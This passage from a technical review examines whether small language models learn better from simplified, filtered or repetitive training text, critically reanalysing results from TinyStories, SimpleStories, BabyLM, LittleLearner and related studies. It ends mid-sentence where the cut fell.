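A small model could write good stories by copying them from its training data. Eldan and Li distinguished three kinds of copying: repeating a story word for word, changing only the names and details, and following the plot of a known story in new words. To look for the first two, they cut off 100 training stories after roughly the first 40% and had the models write new endings. The new endings shared few two-word sequences with the originals. Most of the models' four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the training text. In one example, the most similar story in the corpus contained 29% of the ending's two-word sequences, and the plots were clearly different.

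Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could combine instructions in a new way. In a second version of the corpus, instructions come before each story, such as a plot summary or a list of words to include. They removed every story that had both a summary and a word list, trained a 33-million-parameter model on the rest, and then gave it both. In their published example, the model used all three required words and roughly followed a summary about a bus that envies a car, but left out the operation the bus was supposed to have. This is a modest form of generalisation, and it isn't zero-shot in the strict sense because the model had trained on each type of instruction separately.

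Eldan and Li acknowledge that they could not rule out the third kind of copying, in which a model reuses plots. This is a serious possibility because the corpus is repetitive. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. Every story contained at least one of the hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech. A model could do well by learning these formulas and filling them with new words.

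Small models seem able to learn fluent English from text less formulaic than TinyStories. Finke and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 2 million English stories, each with a set topic, theme, style and first letter. The most common four-word phrase appeared in only 7% of them. A GPT judge scored their best model, which has 35 million parameters including the embedding table, higher than the TinyStories model on all four qualities tested, though only slightly higher on grammar.

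### Filtering ordinary text

Filtering existing text produces simple training data written by people, which avoids the question of how much a large model has passed on through text it generated. Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, collected a vocabulary of 21,000 words from transcripts of adults talking to children. From web pages, books and Wikipedia, they kept only passages made up entirely of those words, about 1.1 billion tokens. They trained masked language models on this text, most with 1 million to 16 million parameters.

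Deshpande and colleagues tested these models by fine-tuning them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The results are therefore not zero-shot scores, but they do show whether small models learn anything useful from simple text. A 13-million-parameter model averaged 60.7 after pretraining and fine-tuning, compared with 47.2 when fine-tuned from random weights. The researchers concluded that pretraining helps even at 1.25 million parameters, but their figures hardly support this. One model of that size scored 48.2 with pretraining and 48.0 without, and the other scored 47.2 with and 48.7 without. Pretraining also made two larger models slightly worse.

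For ten of their designs, Deshpande and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of passages of unfiltered text. These models scored 3% to 20% lower on GLUE tasks filtered to the same vocabulary as the simplified text. Seven of the ten also scored lower on the unfiltered tasks, even though the language of those tasks was closer to their training text. Training on simplified text may therefore prepare models of this size better even for ordinary language, at least when they are fine-tuned afterward.

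Muckatira and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier study, extended it to models that predict the next word and to zero-shot tests. Their filter allows 21,036 words from the same transcripts, plus numbers and symbols. It scans SlimPajama, a large cleaned collection of web text and books, and extends each passage while no more than 1.5% of it falls outside the list. When a passage exceeds that limit, the filter ends it and starts a new one at the next sentence. It then discards passages under 100 tokens for the 2.1-billion-token corpus and under 32 for the 22-billion-token one.

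Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 18 sizes, from 1 million to 165 million parameters, on the smaller corpus. They trained only two models, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on the larger one. For comparison, they trained another 18 models of the same sizes on 2.1 billion tokens of unfiltered SlimPajama. They also filtered the tests, keeping only items whose words were all on the list. This avoids items that a small model may fail because it has never seen one of the words.

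### The headline result, task by task

The study is best known for comparing its 165-million-parameter model, trained on 22 billion tokens of simplified text, with Pythia 1B, a model from the research group EleutherAI that has about six times as many parameters and was trained on much more text. On the filtered tests, the small model averaged 64% and Pythia 1B averaged 62%. *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) cites the study as showing that smaller models with a simplified vocabulary outperformed larger ones, but the scores on individual tests support a weaker conclusion.

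| Test | Guessing | Simplified 165M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | Simplified 165M, unfiltered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 83% | 61% | 68% | 73% |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50% | 76% | 80% | 83% | 71% |
| PIQA (practical goals) | 50% | 65% | 61% | 70% | 63% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 42% | 41% | 56% | 35% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 50% | 79% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
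| SST-2 (opinion of a film) | 50% | 64% | 36% | 65% | 49% |
| MRPC (do two sentences match?) | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| MNLI (implied, contradicted or neither?) | 33% | 35% | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| Average | 45% | 64% | 54% | 62% | 56% |

The small model's lead depends on RTE, where it scored 79% and Pythia 1B scored 50%. Without that test, Pythia 1B leads by about 63% to 62%. The RTE result is also very uncertain, because the filtered test probably had only about 14 items. Muckatira and colleagues don't report the number, but the eight models they compared had only five different scores (50%, 57%, 64%, 71% and 79%), which match 7 to 11 correct answers out of 14. With 14 items, the small model would have got 11 right and Pythia 1B would have got 7.

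A model that guesses on 14 two-choice items gets 11 or more right about 3% of the time. If eight models guessed independently, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one scoring that high. On the unfiltered test, which has many more items, the 165-million-parameter model scored 56%.

Three other tests provide little or no further evidence. On MNLI, all eight models scored between 34% and 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On MRPC, five of the eight scored exactly 67%, about what a model would score by always giving the more common answer.

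The sentiment scores on SST-2 look better, but the small model may simply have called every review negative. It scored 49% on the unfiltered test and 64% on the filtered one, while Pythia 160M scored 51% and 36%. The two models' scores add up to 100% on both versions, as they would if the small model always answered "negative", Pythia always answered "positive", and 64% of the filtered reviews were negative. This isn't proof, but the scores give no reason to think either model can recognise opinions.

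The 165-million-parameter model is clearly above chance on the remaining tests, COPA, BLiMP, PIQA and ARC-Easy. The filtered COPA test was probably small too, but the pattern of scores implies at least 41 items, which would put 83% about four standard errors above chance. The filtered ARC-Easy test seems to have had roughly 340 items, so 42% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Averaged over these four tests, the small model scored 67%, Pythia 1B 69% and Pythia 160M 61%. Meta's OPT 350M, which has about twice as many parameters as the small model, scored 66%. On these averages, simplifying the language made the model about as good as one twice its size, though this result depends mostly on COPA. Without COPA, the small model and Pythia 160M both average 61%. Muckatira and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade continuations of simple stories, with a similar result. The 165-million-parameter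 model was comparable with Pythia 410M on grammar and creativity.

All four scores fall when the tests use ordinary language, including words that the filter had removed, but they stay above chance (last column of the table). The drop is largest on COPA, at 10 points, and smallest on PIQA, at 2.

### Worked examples did not help

In the same study, Muckatira and colleagues tested few-shot in-context learning by placing one to four worked examples in the prompt. They averaged the results over seven filtered tests and three choices of examples.

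| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified 100M | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Simplified 165M | 62% | 56% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| Pythia 160M | 50% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Pythia 1B | 59% | 57% | 57% | 58% | 60% |

The 165-million-parameter model lost 8 points. RTE could account for half of that, since a fall from 79% to 50% on that test alone would lower the average by 4 points. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that models of 100 million to 165 million parameters may be too small for few-shot learning even when the language is simple. This is plausible, but Pythia 1B also gained almost nothing, so these seven tests may not detect few-shot learning well.

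Simplifying the language improved some zero-shot scores without producing few-shot learning. Too little training text is a less likely explanation for the lack of few-shot learning, because the models had processed far more than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that the network components behind in-context learning reportedly need. The filtering might have contributed. It breaks documents into passages, some as short as 32 tokens, and a model that rarely processes long connected text gets little training in using material from much earlier in a text.

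### The same model on simple and ordinary text

Pythia differs from the simplified models in design, vocabulary and amount of training text. The pairs of models that Muckatira and colleagues trained on 2.1 billion tokens allow a much fairer comparison, because both models in each pair have the same size and design and were trained for the same number of steps. These are the scores for the largest pair, with 165 million parameters.

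| Test | Filtered test: simplified text | Filtered test: ordinary text | Unfiltered test: simplified text | Unfiltered test: ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 65.3% | 56.5% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 39.8% | 37.2% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| BLiMP | 79.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The advantage of simplified text is most convincing on PIQA. Models trained on it scored higher on the unfiltered test at 16 of the 18 sizes, so the advantage can't come only from removing hard words from the questions. On ARC-Easy, the advantage disappeared on unfiltered questions, where models trained on ordinary text did better at 15 of the 18 sizes, presumably because school science uses words that adults seldom say to young children. On BLiMP, training on simplified text raised scores by a few points on filtered sentences and made almost no difference on unfiltered ones.

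Muckatira and colleagues report above-chance performance with only 1 million parameters, but this is clear only for grammar. The three smallest models trained on simplified text scored 58% to 62% on unfiltered BLiMP, about the same as the 5-gram model, which only counts short word sequences. The small models did well on irregular verb forms and on matching words like "this" and "these" to their nouns, but were at chance or slightly below on ellipsis. They scored 53% on PIQA and 26% on ARC-Easy, the latter only a point above guessing. So the smallest models had probably learned which words tend to occur together and little else.

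Increasing the amount of simplified text hardly improved the scores. The 165-million-parameter model scored 65% on filtered PIQA whether it was trained on 2.1 billion or 22 billion tokens, and its ARC-Easy score rose from 40% to 42%. The two runs also differed in passage length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but it suggests that the models were close to the best scores their size or training text allowed.

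### Which feature of the text did the work

These experiments show that models with 165 million parameters or fewer can learn grammar and some everyday reasoning about causes and objects, at least when the training language is narrow. They don't show that the narrow vocabulary was responsible, because the filter also changed several other things.

The simplified and ordinary corpora also drew on different sources. Books made up 51% of the simplified 2.1-billion-token corpus but only 4% of the ordinary one, where general web pages were the largest source. A model trained mostly on books might do better on PIQA or COPA because books describe people doing things, regardless of their vocabulary. Muckatira and colleagues note that filtering also changed passage lengths and word frequencies.

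The perplexities also suggest that simplifying the text changed more than its difficulty. At 165 million parameters, the model trained on simplified text had a perplexity of 20.6 on that kind of text, and the model trained on ordinary text had 29.0 on ordinary text. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that small models learn the simple language much better, but these two figures come from different texts. The models trained on ordinary text provide a check, because each was tested on both kinds. Those with fewer than 5 million parameters predicted the simplified text better than ordinary text. The 165-million-parameter model predicted it worse, with a perplexity of 33.9 compared with 29.0, so the text's unfamiliarity mattered more for that model than its simplicity.

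A smaller vocabulary can make the language easier, and it can also help a model by shrinking its embedding table. Deshpande and colleagues describe a 10-million-parameter model that represents each token with 200 numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table takes up all 10 million parameters and leaves none for processing the text. With 20,000 tokens, 6 million remain. When Finke and colleagues replaced GPT-2's vocabulary with one of 4,096 tokens designed for their stories, coherence scores rose by 27 points out of 100, even though the model shrank from 65 million parameters to 35 million.

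This can't explain the differences within Muckatira and colleagues' pairs, where both models had the same number of parameters and vocabulary size. It could explain part of the advantage over Pythia and GPT-2, whose vocabularies are much larger. To test whether simple wording helps by itself, researchers have to keep the content and sources fixed. Velasco and Roque did this by having a large model rewrite the same web pages in plainer language.

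## Experiments on which property of the text matters

Simplified corpora differ from ordinary text in vocabulary, range of topics, repetitiveness and source, and any of these could explain why small models do better on them. To separate these explanations, researchers have changed the wording of a text while keeping its content, changed the intended reader while keeping the method of writing, and compared existing corpora of equal size.

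### Simpler wording with the same content

Velasco and Roque started with 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite them in plainer language. The model worked on one paragraph at a time because it tended to summarise longer passages. If a rewrite was much longer or shorter than the original, they dropped that paragraph from both versions. The simplified corpus has 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words as the original.

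The simplified text is similar in content to the original but not identical. In one example, a person sitting in an office feels bad about not objecting to someone's remarks. The simplified version keeps the feeling and the remarks but leaves out the office.

Velasco and Roque trained models of six sizes on each version, making one pass over the text. Each cell below gives the score for the original text, then the score for the simplified text. The BLiMP Supplement is a set of additional, more varied minimal pairs.

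| Parameters | BLiMP | BLiMP Supplement | EWoK | Entity Tracking | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28M | 67.8 / 66.9 | 55.9 / 57.5 | 52.8 / 52.7 | 16.2 / 18.8 | 33.3 / 31.9 | 56.2 / 55.9 |
| 58M | 69.7 / 70.7 | 59.0 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 53.8 | 26.4 / 18.4 | 39.1 / 33.6 | 57.9 / 58.2 |
| 79M | 70.7 / 70.4 | 60.5 / 61.6 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 28.9 / 20.7 | 38.8 / 38.1 | 58.7 / 59.5 |
| 124M | 71.6 / 71.3 | 62.6 / 63.3 | 54.1 / 54.0 | 25.1 / 21.8 | 38.1 / 38.9 | 58.2 / 60.8 |
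| 256M | 72.4 / 72.5 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 56.2 / 55.1 | 29.7 / 22.6 | 42.1 / 38.8 | 61.0 / 61.1 |
| 500M | 72.2 / 72.6 | 61.9 / 63.8 | 56.7 / 54.9 | 20.8 / 22.1 | 41.0 / 34.0 | 58.2 / 58.0 |

Velasco and Roque conclude that simpler text helps with grammar, while the original text helps with world knowledge and entity tracking. The evidence for the grammar advantage comes from the BLiMP Supplement, where models trained on simplified text scored higher at every size, by 1.6 points on average. On BLiMP itself, each version of the text gave higher scores at three sizes, and the average difference was almost zero.

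The original text's advantage on knowledge is clearest on ARC-Easy, where models trained on it scored higher at five of the six sizes and by 2.9 points on average, perhaps because the rewriting lost some facts. On EWoK their average lead was only half a point, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

On Entity Tracking, models trained on the original text scored 3 to 8 points higher at sizes between 58 million and 256 million parameters, but not at the smallest or largest size. The score fell from 29.7% to 20.8%, about the level of guessing, when the model grew from 256 million to 500 million parameters. Velasco and Roque suspect that 2 billion tokens were too few for the largest model. They may be right, but the BLiMP score barely changed, and one training run per model isn't enough to tell how much of the drop was luck.

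If small models fail because ordinary language is too hard for them, simpler wording should help the smallest models most. Perplexity rose less on simplified text as the models shrank, which fits this prediction. The zero-shot scores do not fit it, because at 28 million parameters the model trained on the original text did better than the one trained on simplified text on five of the eight tests that Velasco and Roque used.

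Muckatira and colleagues' largest filtered-text model had an advantage of nearly 5 points on the ordinary version of PIQA. Velasco and Roque's rewriting of web pages raised PIQA scores by only 0.6 points on average, so the books in the filtered corpus may have contributed more to this advantage than its plain wording did. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten pages still contain 2.76 million different words, over a hundred times as many as the filter allowed.

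### Two versions of the same text

Simplified text may be more useful alongside the original than in place of it. In *Beyond Repetition*, Roque and Velasco (2025) trained models with 124 million and 256 million parameters either on the original text twice or on the original and simplified versions once each. When they used both versions, they either mixed them together, put the simplified text first or put the original first.

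Including the simplified text raised Entity Tracking scores in all six comparisons. The smaller model's score rose from 22.4% to between 28.1% and 36.9%, and the larger one's from 30.1% to between 30.8% and 35.0%. EWoK scores rose by about a point, and BLiMP scores changed by about a point at most. The highest Entity Tracking score came from the smaller model when it read the simplified text last, so plain wording alone does not seem to harm entity tracking. Seeing the same content in two wordings may help, or the test may be very sensitive to small changes in training. Roque and Velasco used a single random seed (the number that fixes a run's starting weights and data order), so their results can't show which explanation is right.

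Training settings can also matter as much as the text. In *Beyond Repetition*, the 256-million-parameter model scored 37.8% on ARC-Easy after two passes over the original text. In the earlier study, a model of the same size scored 42.1% after one pass over that text, with a higher learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). This 4.3-point difference is larger than the 3.3 points by which simplifying the text lowered the model's score.

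### Reading difficulty and repetitiveness

TinyStories is easy to read and repetitive, and Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tried to find out which of these makes it easy to learn. They first repeated Eldan and Li's recipe with Llama 3.1 8B to generate new children's stories. They then asked the same model for stories suited to college graduates, and replaced required words like "dog" and "tree" with harder ones like "itinerant" and "ephemeral". They kept the other instructions the same, such as requests for dialogue or a twist ending.

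The adult stories are hard to read but still formulaic. Two of three randomly chosen examples begin in a "mystical realm" where "the skies raged with perpetual" storms in one story and twilight in the other.

*N-gram diversity* measures this kind of repetition. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and its diversity is:

n-gram diversity = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

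For example, "the dog ran and the dog ran home" contains seven two-word sequences. "The dog" and "dog ran" each occur twice, so only five are different and the diversity is 5/7, or 0.71. In "the dog ran and a small cat slept", all seven are different, so the diversity is 1. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common phrases recur, so comparisons need samples of equal length. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted the different n-grams in equal samples, which gives the same ranking as the ratio.

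| Corpus (about 1 billion tokens each) | School grade | Different words | Different 2-grams | Different 4-grams | Coherence (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2.4 | 64,000 | 2.9 million | 88 million | 90 |
| Llama's children's stories | 2.2 | 150,000 | 3.7 million | 110 million | 90 |
| Llama's adult stories | 9.6 | 320,000 | 7.9 million | 161 million | 94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 10.7 | 5.1 million | 42.6 million | 574 million | 77 |

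The school grade is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate the American school year a reader needs to have reached to understand a text. The adult stories are nearly as hard to read as the web pages but have fewer than a fifth as many different two-token sequences.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, excluding embeddings, each for ten passes over one corpus. Each model continued 1,000 unseen openings, and Llama 3.1 70B graded the continuations for coherence. The 33-million-parameter model trained on adult stories continued adult stories about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B did, and as well as the models trained on children's stories continued children's stories. It also learned faster, scoring above 85 after one pass, while the models trained on children's stories started lower and needed more passes to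 catch up.

Models trained on web pages did much worse. To allow for differences in the training text, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick used a ratio:

learnability = coherence of the model's output / coherence of its training text

This was close to 1 for the machine-written corpora and much lower for the web corpora. N-gram diversity separates the two groups. Reading difficulty can't explain the gap, since the adult stories and FineWeb-Edu are about equally hard to read.

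Repetitive text is plausibly easier for a small model because it has fewer patterns to learn and the next word is easier to predict from the last few. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) provides some support for this. It compared a model's predictions with simple rules based on counts from the training text, using at most the last seven tokens. The best-fitting rule had the same top choice as the model for 79% of predictions on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how well the rules work, because Nguyen chose the best rule separately for each prediction after seeing the model's output. The Wikipedia model was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that short word patterns account for more of a model's predictions on TinyStories than on Wikipedia.

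Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's evidence against reading difficulty is stronger than their evidence for n-gram diversity. The correlation with n-gram diversity comes mainly from the gap between two clusters, machine-written text and web text, which also differ in coherence, format and range of topics. Among the machine-written corpora in the table, the adult stories have the highest n-gram diversity, yet models learned them fastest. A Llama model wrote those stories and the grader is also a Llama model, so it may favour their style.

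High coherence on familiar text did not carry over to other text. In one test, a children's story described Lily and Tom finding a box with a sign promising a prize. The 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had them find chocolate and share it. A model of the same size trained on adult stories wrote about Lily's popularity and her Instagram blog, and then had her go out "as a bird".

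### Simple stories with more variety

Finke and colleagues created the SimpleStories corpus in response to the uniformity of TinyStories. It provides a test of whether simple text has to be repetitive. Its stories have higher n-gram diversity than TinyStories, especially for longer sequences, but are still easy to read. Their average school grade is 3.1, compared with 2.6 for TinyStories by the same calculation, and ratings from a GPT judge showed no significant difference in simplicity.

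Finke and colleagues also found traces of the repetition inside models. They trained a one-layer model on each corpus and ranked the links each model had learned from one token to the next. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of a text to "once". Nearly all the strongest links in the SimpleStories model joined pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety".

SimpleStories has more diverse n-grams than TinyStories, so it should have produced worse models if low n-gram diversity were all that made text learnable. Its best model received higher grades, but much of that advantage came from the model's smaller token vocabulary, and Finke and colleagues did not train a TinyStories model with an equivalent vocabulary. Their results show that small models can learn from text more varied than TinyStories, but not that the variety improved them.

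### Speech to children and Wikipedia

Transcripts of adults talking to children are a natural example of simple, repetitive language. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compares them with equal amounts of Wikipedia text in English, French and German. The English corpora have 4.3 million words each. The average sentence has 6 words in the transcripts and 25 in Wikipedia, and the transcripts have a quarter as many different two-word sequences.

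The transcripts should be much easier to learn from, judging by their n-gram diversity, but the models trained on them were not consistently better at grammar. The scores are for next-word models and are averaged over three seeds.

| Grammar test | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement, English | 60% | 71% |
| Subject-verb agreement, French | 64% | 80% |
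| Subject-verb agreement, German | 69% | 81% |

The tie on BLiMP is not very informative, because a 5-gram model also scores 61%. The transcripts' advantage on Zorro comes partly from sentence pairs that involve questions, and questions make up 40% of the English transcripts. Models trained on Wikipedia are clearly better at agreement in all three languages.

Word frequency can distort such comparisons. One agreement pair contrasts "the pilot smiles" with "the pilot smile". The word "smiles" occurs 180 times in the transcripts and 19 times in the Wikipedia sample, while "pilot" occurs 73 and 263 times. A model may therefore fail because it has rarely seen a word, even if it has learned the rule. Padovani and colleagues wrote new pairs with a balanced range of common and rare words from each corpus, and again found that training on speech to children did not produce better grammar. They cite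 a similar result from *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024), in which models trained only on speech to children did worse than models trained on more varied text.

### The BabyLM corpus and Britannica

The sharpest trade-off between abilities appears in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, where Vaira, Chavales and Nugues compared the BabyLM corpus of 2026 with the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The BabyLM corpus includes speech to children, other dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. It consists mostly of fragments, with an average of 8.6 words per document, compared with 1,089 words per article in Britannica.

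Vaira and colleagues trained models with 58 million parameters on 10 million or 37 million words from each corpus, using two seeds. In the main comparison, they used distillation, so each model learned from the text and from the predictions of two larger models trained on the same text. The table shows BabyLM's score minus Britannica's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Words | Seed | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
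|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | First | +7.1 (3.0 to 11.1) | −22.3 (−25.0 to −19.2) |
| 10 million | Second | +8.2 (4.1 to 12.4) | −17.0 (−19.8 to −14.0) |
| 37 million | First | +10.3 (7.2 to 13.8) | −4.7 (−7.1 to −2.4) |
| 37 million | Second | +10.8 (7.5 to 14.5) | −5.1 (−7.4 to −2.9) |

The intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of test items but not variation between training runs, and there are only two seeds. The corpora have the same number of words, but BabyLM's text yields 1.37 times as many tokens, so its models trained for longer. When Vaira and colleagues used the first seed to train the 10-million-word BabyLM model for as many steps as its Britannica counterpart, its lead on BLiMP shrank to 5.5 points, and it trailed by 20.7 points on Entity Tracking.

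BabyLM led on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons that Vaira and colleagues made across model types, budgets and seeds. The reason for this lead is less clear, especially since Padovani and colleagues found no BLiMP advantage for speech to children over Wikipedia. One possible reason is that some of BLiMP's words are rare in an encyclopaedia from 1911.

Britannica led in 18 of the 20 comparisons on Entity Tracking, but many of the scores are close to or below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are from the 58-million-parameter models with the first seed.

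| Words | Training | Britannica | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | With distillation | 37.1% | 14.8% |
| 10 million | Without distillation | 26.1% | 23.1% |
| 37 million | With distillation | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| 37 million | Without distillation | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Nearly a quarter of the 22-point gap comes from the BabyLM model scoring below chance, which suggests that it tended to choose certain kinds of wrong answer. The gap also depends heavily on distillation. Without distillation, at 10 million words, Britannica led by 3 points with the first seed and BabyLM led by 6.5 points with the second.

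Britannica's score of 37.1% is well above chance but hard to interpret as a skill learned from the encyclopaedia. The two larger models that supplied the predictions scored only 26.1% and 25.4%, and the score fell to 21.8% when the smaller model was trained on nearly four times as much text. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long articles on a single subject could teach a model to keep track of things. They have no evidence of how this would work, and they warn that the size of the effect varies with the seed. The score seems at least as likely to reflect a change in which wrong answers the model tends to choose.

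### What an average conceals

The studies reached different conclusions about which property of the text matters most, but none found a corpus that was best at everything. Plainer web text did slightly better on the BLiMP Supplement and worse on school science. Within grammar, speech to children helped with questions but hurt agreement. The same corpus could therefore look better or worse depending on which tests the researchers chose.

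Averaging the tests does not solve this problem. After distillation on 10 million words with the first seed, the Britannica model averaged 49.9% over BLiMP, its Supplement, EWoK, Entity Tracking and COMPS, and the BabyLM model averaged 49.1%. The two models differed by 7 points on BLiMP, 10 on the Supplement and 22 on Entity Tracking, but anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the choice of corpus hardly mattered.

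## Experiments that leave knowledge out of the training text

To test whether an ability goes beyond the training text, researchers delete one kind of content from a corpus, train a model from scratch on the rest, and train a matched control on the unfiltered text. They then test both models on the deleted content. If the filtered model can still do the task, it must have generalised from other text, but if only the control can do it, the deleted text mattered. This method is more direct than comparing existing corpora, which can't show whether a model has generalised because any of them may contain examples of the skill being tested.

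Both conclusions depend on the filter. If it misses some examples, memorisation can look like generalisation, and removing too much text can take away the material a model would have generalised from. The results so far also depend heavily on the subject. Small models can often handle a grammatical construction that was removed from their training text, but much larger models have learned little mathematics above the level of the text they were trained on.

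### Filtering the web down to elementary school

For LittleLearner, Li and colleagues started with the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu and tried to keep only what American schools teach from kindergarten to grade 5, when pupils are about 10 or 11. They applied five filters in turn. The first uses estimates of the age at which people learn each word, and discards a passage if more than 5% of its words come after age 12. The next two are classifiers that sort passages by school level. Li and colleagues trained them on a sample labelled by Google's Gemini, since having Gemini label everything would have cost about $46 million. The fourth removes passages with notation such as exponents, roots and algebraic equations. The last removes passages containing words that are much more common in advanced text, as measured by:

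score(word) = log₂(rate in advanced text / rate in elementary text)

A word that is four times as common in advanced text scores 2.

The filter is deliberately strict. In a test on 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, it kept no passages from above grade 5 but also rejected about 65% of the elementary ones, especially longer passages. In another collection, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 passages for older pupils. Li and colleagues read these and found that only three (0.05% of the 6,000) clearly taught something too advanced, such as the exterior angles of polygons.

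They also searched the finished corpus for 126 phrases from the curriculum for grade 6 and above, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million tokens, though most of that text presumably teaches nothing advanced. LittleLearner does seem to have picked up some advanced vocabulary. When asked what DNA is, it answered that DNA is the instructions for how we will look when we get old.

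In the last stage of pretraining, 9% of the mixture was text that Gemini had rewritten, mostly worked mathematics and instructions with answers. LittleLearner's scores on elementary mathematics are therefore not strictly zero-shot. This matters less for harder mathematics, because the rewritten text covered only elementary material.

### Mathematics and science above grade 5

Li and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.3 billion and 5 billion parameters on the filtered text, and trained a control of each size on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. The mathematics problems came from MathCAMPS, a set of generated questions that each match one item in the American curriculum. The models wrote out solutions, and the main score is the share of single attempts that reached the right answer. The elementary and advanced problems are about equally easy to read, so harder wording can't explain a lower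 score on the advanced ones.

The smallest LittleLearner beat its control on elementary problems. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no algebra or calculus competing for its limited capacity, the same reasoning that motivated the simplified corpora. The advantage disappeared in the larger models, as this explanation would predict, but the 5-billion-parameter LittleLearner was still better than its control at predicting elementary text. The control's model card, published with LittleLearner, gives 0.536 bits per byte for LittleLearner and 0.644 for the control (lower is better).

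Larger models made modest gains on problems from grades 6 and 7, but these gains may not reflect much new mathematics. Some grade 6 standards ask pupils to do familiar arithmetic more fluently, and a test scored only on final answers can't measure that fluency. Li and colleagues dropped one grade 6 standard because its problems were grade 3 subtraction, such as finding how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. In grade 7, LittleLearner did worse on bare decimal arithmetic than on similar word problems, while the control did about equally well on both.

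Grade 8 is the clearest test because its material lies well outside the training text. LittleLearner scored near zero on it at all three sizes. Allowing more attempts helped at first, but the gains slowed by about 100 attempts per problem and had essentially stopped well before 1,024. At 1,024 attempts, LittleLearner had solved fewer than half as many problems as its control according to the main text, or about two-thirds as many according to the appendix. Both figures are hard to interpret because a model given that many attempts may sometimes find the answer by luck.

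The control wasn't good at advanced mathematics either. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models that read numbers one digit at a time, the control solved 10.3% of problems from above grade 5 and LittleLearner solved 1.8%. Removing the advanced text clearly lowered the score, but a model of this size learned only a little of the mathematics even when the text was included.

Li and colleagues also tested science knowledge with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which they sorted by whether the elementary curriculum covers the topic. LittleLearner's accuracy fell sharply on the advanced questions, while the control's did not. LittleLearner usually made something up, for instance that Schrödinger's cat is "a cat with two faces". The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the filter worked, but the questions are a weak test of generalisation because a model can't deduce most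 scientific facts from other text.

### Trying to raise the limit

Li and colleagues tried two ways of improving the 5-billion-parameter model. One was further training, first on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They ran the reinforcement learning once with elementary problems and once with problems from all grades. Both versions improved the model's performance on elementary mathematics, but neither helped much above grade 5, and including harder problems gave no extra benefit. The control improved considerably more on advanced problems.

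The experiment shows that strengthening the model's occasional successes did not produce new skills, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have learned them from being taught. Between rounds of training, the researchers narrowed the pool to problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. Any problem it never solved would have dropped out, so the all-grades version may have included little practice on the mathematics LittleLearner lacked.

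The other approach was to put three worked examples in the prompt.

| Prompt | Elementary problems | Problems above grade 5 | Average length of answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 |
| Solutions as equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 |
| Answers without solutions | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 |

The model copied the length and style of the examples without learning the method. Brief examples made its performance worse, probably because it then skipped the working. Written explanations of each method had no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the prompt may be weaker at this size than in the largest models, so the test may reflect that weakness more than the limits of an elementary education.

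The project page summarises the findings as "Elicitation, not acquisition", meaning that each method only drew out what the model had already learned. That is a fair description of these experiments, although the reinforcement learning was not really designed to teach the model anything new.

### Removing a grammatical construction

Grammar experiments use much smaller models and remove much less text. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 of these phrases in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They removed all of these phrases, repeated other text to keep the corpus the same length, and trained models on both versions with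 three random seeds each.

The test consisted of 2,027 such phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the corpus. To get one right, a model had to score it above all four damaged versions, which either swapped the adjective and number or left out the article, adjective or number. The score corrects for length and for how common the words are:

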